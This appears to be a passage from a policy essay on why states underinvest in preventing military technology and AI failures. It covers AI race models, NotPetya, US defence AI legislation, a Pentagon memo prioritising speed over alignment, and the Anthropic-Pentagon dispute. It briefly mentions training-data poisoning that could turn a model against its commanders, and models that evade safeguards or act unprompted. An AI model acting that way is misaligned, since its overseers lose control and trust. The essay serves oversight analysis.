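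The last three rows show Polborn's most surprising result, that two rivals can be the worst case. With three or ten competitors, a small lead is less likely to beat everyone, so each player is less tempted to loosen control. Each player's own loss from a catastrophe hardly changes because, in Polborn's words, "dead is dead". In an ordinary pollution problem, by contrast, more polluters make things worse because each bears a smaller share of the harm.

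I would not build a policy on this result, because it depends on all the players facing the same unknown danger point. Under that assumption, ten states with equally loose control are no more dangerous than one. If each state's system could fail in its own way, as in the example with the 27% risk, adding competitors would add risk, which could easily outweigh the benefit.

In this model, how decisive AI will be in war therefore matters more than how many states have it. A secure nuclear arsenal should lower the stakes, since a state that can always retaliate has less to fear from losing a contest over drones. Governments that expect the first superintelligent system to settle everything would behave as if α were very high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developers who abandon safety may build superintelligence first, and that regulation is hard to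 impose beyond one state's borders.

Other models have less pessimistic results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper, argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms under a shared risk of disaster. They find that a low risk sustains perpetual racing while a high risk rules it out, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back together.

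The players also have to estimate the risk, and experts can get it badly wrong. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, was prepared to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. Bomb designers later made such a mistake when they underestimated how much one form of lithium would add to the explosion of a hydrogen bomb, which had two and a half times the force they had calculated.

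### Danzig's warning and NotPetya

That explosion was the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, and its fallout contaminated more than 600 people, according to *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, a Breaking Defense interview with former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. Danzig uses the test as one example of how armed forces lose control of what they build.

Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) argues that American strategy relies on having better technology than any rival, partly to deter attacks, but that deterrence doesn't prevent accidents and rivals soon acquire whatever the United States invents. Danzig expected rivals' safety standards to be lower and less well funded than American ones. Pathogens, AI systems and computer viruses that they release by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs".

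He therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents keep control of their own technology, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, joint contingency plans and treaties. He also wanted weapons designed with safeguards, and more planning for accidents that happen anyway. He thought keeping a human in the loop would help less and less, because the human sees the battle through the same computers that might be wrong.

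Breaking Defense also reproduces a checklist that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, uses before it starts a programme. One item is whether the agency would regret developing the technology if somebody leaked, stole or copied it.

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows why this question is worth asking. Hackers had stolen EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, from the US National Security Agency and published it that April. Russian military intelligence then built it into NotPetya, a program that spread by itself and permanently scrambled the data on each machine it infected. They released NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used.

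NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine within hours because multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in Wired, reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The American drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. It also hit companies in Russia, including the oil company Rosneft.

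Russia's share of the damage was probably small. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers in 2020, but Russia denied responsibility and paid no compensation. The United States had developed part of the weapon and bore some of the cost through firms like Merck. This fits Danzig's warning, except that the lapse in security was American.

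NotPetya shows that military software can cross borders faster than anyone can respond, and that the state releasing it may not be able to keep it out of its own country. It had no AI in it, though, and it may not have been a failure in the sense used here, because the attackers might have expected it to spread and not cared, or even wanted to punish foreign firms that did business in Ukraine.

The NotPetya attack also involved two kinds of public good. Microsoft had released a patch against EternalBlue three months earlier, but NotPetya could steal passwords from one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones on the same network. Protection inside a company was therefore close to a weakest-link good. Recovery was a best-shot good, because one surviving copy of the data was enough. Maersk had lost the data that controlled access to its network on every server except one in Ghana,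 which a power cut had disconnected, and it could rebuild from that copy.

### What armed forces are doing about it

No armed force appears to publish what it spends on preventing a loss of control over AI, so the best evidence is American law and staffing. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists seven provisions that Apollo considers useful in the US defence authorization act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, so it would like governments to do more of this testing.

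Two of the seven require policies and standards to protect military AI from tampering. Apollo argues that an enemy could poison a model's training data and so make it act against its commanders' intentions. A third creates a team to assess the models the Pentagon uses, and a fourth allows new research institutes that could develop tests for military AI.

Section 1535 deals most directly with advanced AI. It required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. The full text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must:

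- write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence
- assess whether humans will be able to override such systems
- estimate the money and staff that the Pentagon will need
- meet at least once every three months

Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The section sets aside no money and expires at the end of 2027.

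Congress may go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next act that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work, though the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

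By mid-October the House had passed its own version, but the full Senate had not yet passed one, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A House amendment from June proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon (House Rules Committee, 2026).

A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report when a model evades its safeguards or acts without a prompt. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, writes that companies would have seven days to report worrying behaviour once they knew it was serious, and 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model.

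Existing oversight is thin. The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme is supposed to make its systems trustworthy, but the office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department then had 378 uses of AI (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*). GAO surveyed ten of them. Officials said that four had no requirements matching the programme's principles, and they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output of three (EconoTimes 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*).

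The Pentagon has been much quicker to buy AI. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, and its January 2026 strategy puts speed first.

A low cost share does not easily explain this gap. Most of the 378 systems would harm American forces or missions first if they failed, and the Responsible AI office exists partly so that American troops can trust the systems. The neglect looks more like the Osprey's missing tests than indifference to foreigners. Officials may also think a global loss of control is too unlikely to plan for, or that slowing down is more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries face the choice of whether to slow down particularly when they believe others are not taking comparable precautions.

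The US government has little public information about how careful China, its main rival, is with advanced AI. An amendment proposed in the House in August 2025 called for the Pentagon to assess China's progress towards advanced AI, including its "efforts to prevent loss of control" (House Rules Committee (2025)). Section 1535, as Congress passed it, directs the steering committee to study how adversaries might use advanced AI and how to defend against that use, but it does not mention accidents they might have.

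## Is underinvestment concentrated in the costs that others bear?

If the hypothesis is right, states neglect failures most when foreigners bear the harm. The evidence from cases so far is mixed, partly because it comes from comparing reactions to very different accidents. A direct test would measure whether the same money would do more good if states spent it on failures that harm foreigners or on failures that harm the state itself.

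### What a fair test would measure

The earlier model showed that comparing budgets would reveal little. Dividing each budget by the remaining expected harm is better, but it can still mislead. In the example of a $10 billion failure, a state that bears the whole cost spends $150 million on the easier problem, leaving $50 million of expected harm, and $320 million on the harder one, leaving $200 million. It therefore spends $3 per dollar of remaining harm on the easier problem and $1.60 on the harder one, though it cares equally about both.

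Underinvestment is better measured by how much harm the next $1 million of spending would prevent. In the model, a state that counts every victim in full stops spending when the next $1 million would prevent only $1 million of harm. If it counts a tenth of the harm, it stops when the next $1 million would still prevent $10 million. In general, a state that counts a share θ of the harm stops when the next dollar would prevent 1/θ dollars of harm, so an auditor could use this figure to infer θ.

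Suppose a state could spend another $1 million on safety and prevent either $2 million of harm from friendly fire or $20 million of harm to foreign civilians. The state is then behaving as if it counted half of the harm from friendly fire and a twentieth of the harm to civilians, as we would expect if underinvestment were concentrated in the costs that others bear. An auditor would have to value every life equally, because a lower value for foreigners' lives would hide the neglect.

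### Friendly fire and civilian harm compared

The United States publishes more figures than most states, but they can support almost any answer. The table divides spending on two US efforts by the deaths each was meant to prevent. One is BCIS, the Army's cancelled device for identifying friendly vehicles, and the other is the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme.

| Spending | Deaths | Spending per death |
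|---|---|---|
| $132 million on BCIS up to 2000 | 35 Americans killed by friendly fire in 1991 | $3.8 million |
| $80 million, a year of civilian protection at full size | 153 civilians the Pentagon acknowledged killing in 2025 | $520,000 |
| About $10 million, a year of civilian protection after the cuts, if money fell as fast as staff | The same 153 civilians | $65,000 |
| $80 million, a year of civilian protection at full size | 2 civilians, in an imaginary quiet year | $40 million |

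The top two rows suggest that the Pentagon spent seven times as much per American death. The bottom row reverses the result, and the data do not show which year is typical.

All four rows also count people who died despite the spending or before it started, but the test requires the number whom a little more money would have saved. The closest thing to such an estimate is the study of mock battles, in which a device like BCIS would have helped in a sixth of friendly-fire cases. The Pentagon has never produced one for civilian protection.

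Much of the spending data is missing too. Digital maps and aircraft transponders reduce friendly fire, and military lawyers and guided bombs reduce civilian deaths, but the Pentagon also funds them for other reasons, and no public budget separates out the share spent on safety.

Since nobody can run the full test, the best remaining evidence is how states treat failures that clearly hurt themselves.

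### The cuts to the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office oversees realistic trials of new weapons and reports independently to Congress. It most obviously protects American troops.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94 before the order and 46 after it. GAO instead counted authorized civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter that put the budget cut at almost 80%.

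Hegseth's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that found redundant work not required by law. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, nearly four times the cost of the whole civilian-protection programme. A year later, the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify the change, according to the letter from Warren and her colleagues.

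GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that DOT&E's remaining staff had more programmes to watch, some in fields they did not know, and that they lost access to test data for about two months. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the programmes dropped had finished testing or ended. But *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the government waste monitor POGO, noted that the Army's new rifle was no longer on the list, although rifle failures were one reason the office existed. The Pentagon also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. GAO had not confirmed any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops as a result.

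*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome had helped trigger the cuts. Golden Dome is a planned missile shield over the United States, so if it failed, the missiles would land on American cities. If the sources are right, self-interest did not protect testing even where Americans themselves would suffer from a failure. A bad test result would hurt the officials in charge immediately, whereas an attack that exposed the fault might never come, or might come under their successors.

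The order came in the same year that the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff by nearly 90%. The testing office lost about three-quarters of its civilian posts and had recovered to 45 by September 2025, while the Pentagon has not announced any restoration of the civilian-protection programme. The difference is consistent with the hypothesis, but it is minor compared with the size of both cuts.

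One argument for less testing is that it could get better weapons to soldiers sooner. GAO found in 2025 that major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver anything usable, and programme managers often blame delays on problems found in tests. Going without a better weapon for a decade also harms soldiers. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On that view, he was trading one self-borne cost for another. He might be right about some weapons, but he cut the office that could have measured the trade-off.

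Outsiders can no longer check much of this, because the office removed its annual reports from its website in 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Those reports were among the few public records of how well American weapons perform.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues what its designers and users intend.

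The memo contains several practical steps:

- Units should receive the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and the ability to deliver them this fast becomes a main criterion for buying models.
- Test and evaluation appears in a list of "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding, alongside slow contracting and hiring.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law.
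- Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

Hegseth also ordered metrics for deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and made them the main basis for future funding. He ordered none for accidents or errors. A project leader whose software sometimes misleads its users could therefore score well for a long time, unless the errors are bad enough to reduce the measured effect on missions.

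Hegseth did not distinguish failures that hurt foreigners from failures that hurt Americans. The same shortened tests would apply to an AI agent that routes ammunition, whose failures would harm only the US Army. The strategy is therefore evidence of a general willingness to accept risk, which the race models described earlier would predict from rivalry alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thinks the department has misjudged its own interest, because autonomy is most useful under jamming and time pressure, when software is most likely to fail and people are least able to correct it.

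The memo's 30-day rule could make units safer, because AI models have improved so quickly that a year-old model may make more mistakes than a new one with less testing. But a newer model can also fail in new ways, and 30 days leaves little time to find them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The memo also required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude model was already running on classified networks, refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

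Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the best AI systems of the time were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He said he would not supply a product that put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He was appealing to the Pentagon's self-interest, since the people he named were American. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

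Several hours before Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the department wanted AI weapons that worked without human involvement. He said Anthropic's limits could endanger operations and troops, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war if it thought the military had crossed its "red lines", according to The News International's *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*.

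In March the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred it from military contracts. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month before the ruling, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would.

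Both sides therefore claimed to be protecting American troops, Anthropic from software that attacks the wrong target and the Pentagon from software that refuses to attack the right one. In the firing-threshold formula, these are the costs of a wrongful shot and a missed enemy. Both sides were describing costs that fall on the United States, so indifference to foreigners cannot explain their disagreement, which was about how often the software would fail and who should decide.

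The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models, but that the Pentagon had not been trying to put them in autonomous weapons. He also thought a weapon that used one would struggle to pass the Pentagon's own review. Anthropic also had an interest in its reputation for caution, though it says the ban cost it billions of dollars.

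Horowitz said that operators and field commanders push hard for weapons to work because they can die if a weapon is unreliable. He worried more about senior leaders who trust an AI dashboard too much, because they may lack the training and incentives that discipline soldiers.

### Unexploded submunitions

Cluster munitions are a good test because the same fault harms both an army and foreign civilians. A cluster rocket, shell or bomb opens in the air and scatters small explosives called submunitions. Some fail to explode on landing and remain dangerous for years. One launcher's full load of 12 American M26 rockets scattered 7,728 submunitions. The Army estimated that 16% failed, which would leave about 1,240 duds.

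In the 1991 Gulf War, American duds killed 22 American troops and wounded 58, according to Human Rights Watch. Some of the victims had picked up the duds. The group estimated that duds killed or injured more than 4,000 civilians in Kuwait and Iraq after the war. Americans were therefore only about 2% of the recorded casualties, but duds still killed more than half as many Americans as the friendly fire that caused an outcry, which killed 35.

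| Year | American rule | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | New submunitions entering full production from late 2004 must work at least 99% of the time | Duds in the Gulf and Kosovo |
| 2008 | From the end of 2018, American forces may not use cluster munitions that leave more than 1% duds | Duds in Lebanon and a treaty banning most cluster munitions |
| 2017 | Commanders may keep using old stocks until better weapons replace them | Too few replacements, and fear of a major war |

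Both groups' deaths seem to have contributed to the 2001 rule. Defense Secretary William Cohen cited experience in the Gulf and Kosovo, as well as simulations of a major war in which American troops might have to cross ground that their own artillery had hit. But the rule came ten years after the Gulf War and exempted existing weapons. In 2003, American and British forces used almost 13,000 cluster munitions, containing nearly two million submunitions, in Iraq.

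Foreign civilians' deaths had more influence in 2008, although the United States had not caused most of them. Israel scattered as many as four million submunitions over southern Lebanon in 2006, and those that failed to explode killed and maimed people returning home. Norway then led talks on a ban on cluster munitions, and more than 100 states adopted the treaty text in May 2008. In July, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced an American policy that acknowledged the need to reduce harm to civilians but rejected a ban. It gave the military ten years to comply. With many NATO allies about to join the treaty, the deaths in Lebanon had become a diplomatic problem for Washington.

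No deaths prompted the 2017 reversal. The Pentagon argued that giving up its old cluster munitions before it had replacements could lose battles and lead to more deaths, including civilian ones. Planners were worried about North Korea, whose massed artillery and troops are the kind of target cluster munitions were designed to hit.

Under the hypothesis, the military should have fixed the problem promptly once duds had killed Americans. It did not, and the strictest rule followed deaths in Lebanon. The reversal of that rule fits the hypothesis better, because the military dropped a limit that mainly protected others when keeping it seemed dangerous to its own forces. Even so, the old rules had some effect on spending, as the Army developed a rocket warhead that scatters about 180,000 tungsten fragments and leaves no explosive duds.

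### States that fight on their own soil

Duds from the shells Ukraine fires on its own territory endanger its own people. In July 2023, the United States began sending it cluster shells with a dud rate that the Pentagon put at no more than 2.35%, above the American limit of 1%. Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, promised not to use them in cities, to record where they landed and to clear those areas after the war. One would expect these precautions from a state that takes the harm into account. But Ukraine may have taken less care earlier. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian cluster rockets killed at least eight civilians in 2022 in Izium, a Ukrainian city then under Russian occupation, though Ukraine denied it.

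Other states near Russia have also accepted more danger to their own people. Lithuania left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland also decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which they would lay mostly on their own land. This may be sensible, since a Russian occupation could be far worse than the mines. A state can have reason to accept such dangers even when its cost share is close to 1, if losing a war would be bad enough.

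Evidence from South Korea supports the hypothesis more clearly. About half the country's population lives in greater Seoul, close to the border. When five North Korean drones crossed in December 2022, South Korean forces fired about 100 rounds but held back over populated areas for fear of hitting civilians, and all five drones escaped. In March 2025, two South Korean fighters on exercise bombed the town of Pocheon after a pilot entered the wrong coordinates, injuring dozens of people. Within about a week, the air force apologised and removed two commanders, and investigators opened a criminal case against the pilots. The United States has been far slower to answer for the strike on the school in Minab.

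An example closer to AI is the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun that the South Korean company DoDAAM designed to find and shoot people automatically. A DoDAAM engineer told the BBC in 2015 that every customer had asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake, so a person has to unlock it before it fires. Buyers in the Gulf had placed the guns around their air bases, where a mistake would probably have killed their own staff.

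These examples come from peacetime or from a brief incursion, when waiting did little harm. The 2022 drones carried cameras, and South Korean gunners might take more risks if the next ones carried explosives.

A state defending its own territory can still make mistakes whose costs fall on others. Taiwan's military plans to sink an invasion fleet at sea, partly with drones, before troops can land. If the software confused a merchant ship in the strait with a warship, the dead would probably be foreign sailors. China has practised moving troops on civilian ferries, and using them in an invasion would make such errors more likely. A mistake on a Taiwanese beach would instead endanger Taiwan's own soldiers and residents. If the hypothesis is right, Taiwan will set stricter rules for drones on land than at sea, but it has not published either set.

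Ukraine and Russia should offer the best comparison, but neither army reports how often its self-guiding drones choose the wrong target. Civilian deaths can't be used instead, because UN investigators concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators around Kherson had attacked civilians deliberately. Those deaths were not failures, so they are not evidence of how well Russia tests its software.

States also don't always admit to the costs they bear. In September 2023, a missile hit a market in Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least 15 people. Ukraine blamed Russia, but The New York Times collected evidence that it was a stray Ukrainian air defence missile.

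### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even if armies do less to prevent harm to outsiders, the reason might not be that outsiders bear it. A government could neglect loss of control and wars started by AI errors simply because it has never seen either. But rarity would not explain neglect of civilian deaths, which have been far more common than friendly-fire deaths in recent American operations.

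Harm to civilians is also harder to rehearse than friendly fire. At a training centre, an army can fit sensors to every friendly vehicle and record exactly who shot whom. It cannot recruit the residents of an Iranian town for an exercise, and actors will not reproduce all the ways families move around during a war. Extra money may therefore buy less safety for civilians, which in the model means a lower k. Even a state that valued all lives equally might then spend less on protecting civilians than on protecting its own soldiers.

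Armies are also slower to learn about harm to outsiders than about their own losses, and the facts are easier to dispute. Unexploded munitions kill people after the army has gone home. The enemy may control the site of a strike and lie about it, while the attacker has its own reasons to doubt witnesses. An army that believed its own low count of the harm would spend too little on preventing it, even if it cared a great deal.

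*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) offers an explanation that covers both kinds of cost. It describes how the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an explicit upper limit for the risk from nuclear power, of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI and that enthusiasm for an arms race has taken their place, endangering soldiers as well as civilians. Without an agreed limit, nobody can hold a programme manager to one, whether the risk falls on soldiers or civilians.

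Past cases can help to separate visibility from cost-bearing.

| | Quickly noticed, hard to deny | Slowly noticed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm to the state's own people** | The Gettysburg shootdown in 2024: more than $55 million of repairs within a year | Smoke from burn pits at American bases: the government refused most veterans' claims until Congress changed the law in 2022 |
| **Harm to outsiders** | Iran Air 655: an inquiry in seven weeks, payment after more than seven years | Most air strikes in Iraq and Syria: no acknowledgement or payment |

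The burn pits count against the hypothesis. The victims were American soldiers, whose care the government pays for, but the government took about two decades to accept most of the cost because the illnesses developed slowly and doctors disagreed about the cause. The table has only one example in each cell, but it suggests that visibility matters at least as much as nationality. The school in Minab is an exception, because the harm was known worldwide within days and the Pentagon still published nothing.

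A better comparison would keep the weapon, the place and the kind of mistake the same and change only the victims. The American drone campaign in Pakistan comes close. In January 2015, a strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, who the CIA did not know were there. President Obama publicly apologised that April, and the United States later paid Lo Porto's family about €1.2 million. Pakistani families whose relatives died in the same campaign almost never received an acknowledgement, let alone money. Some of the difference arose because the hostages' names were easier to confirm. But the United States had also privately confirmed some Pakistani deaths, and Italy was an ally whose government could demand an answer.

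Records that armies already hold could provide more evidence. If the same air defence system used a higher firing threshold near its own side's airfields than near foreign airports, with similar threats in both places, the rarity of failures and their slow discovery could not explain the difference. Comparing repair times for faults that endanger an army's own forces with those for faults that endanger others would also help, provided that engineers had documented the faults before anyone died and the repairs were about equally difficult.

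Near misses would be especially useful evidence because they raise no disputes over casualty counts or the credibility of witnesses. The database of failures that the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June 2026 would include them. If near misses with American jets led to software changes and near misses with airliners did not, disputed facts would be a poor explanation for the difference.
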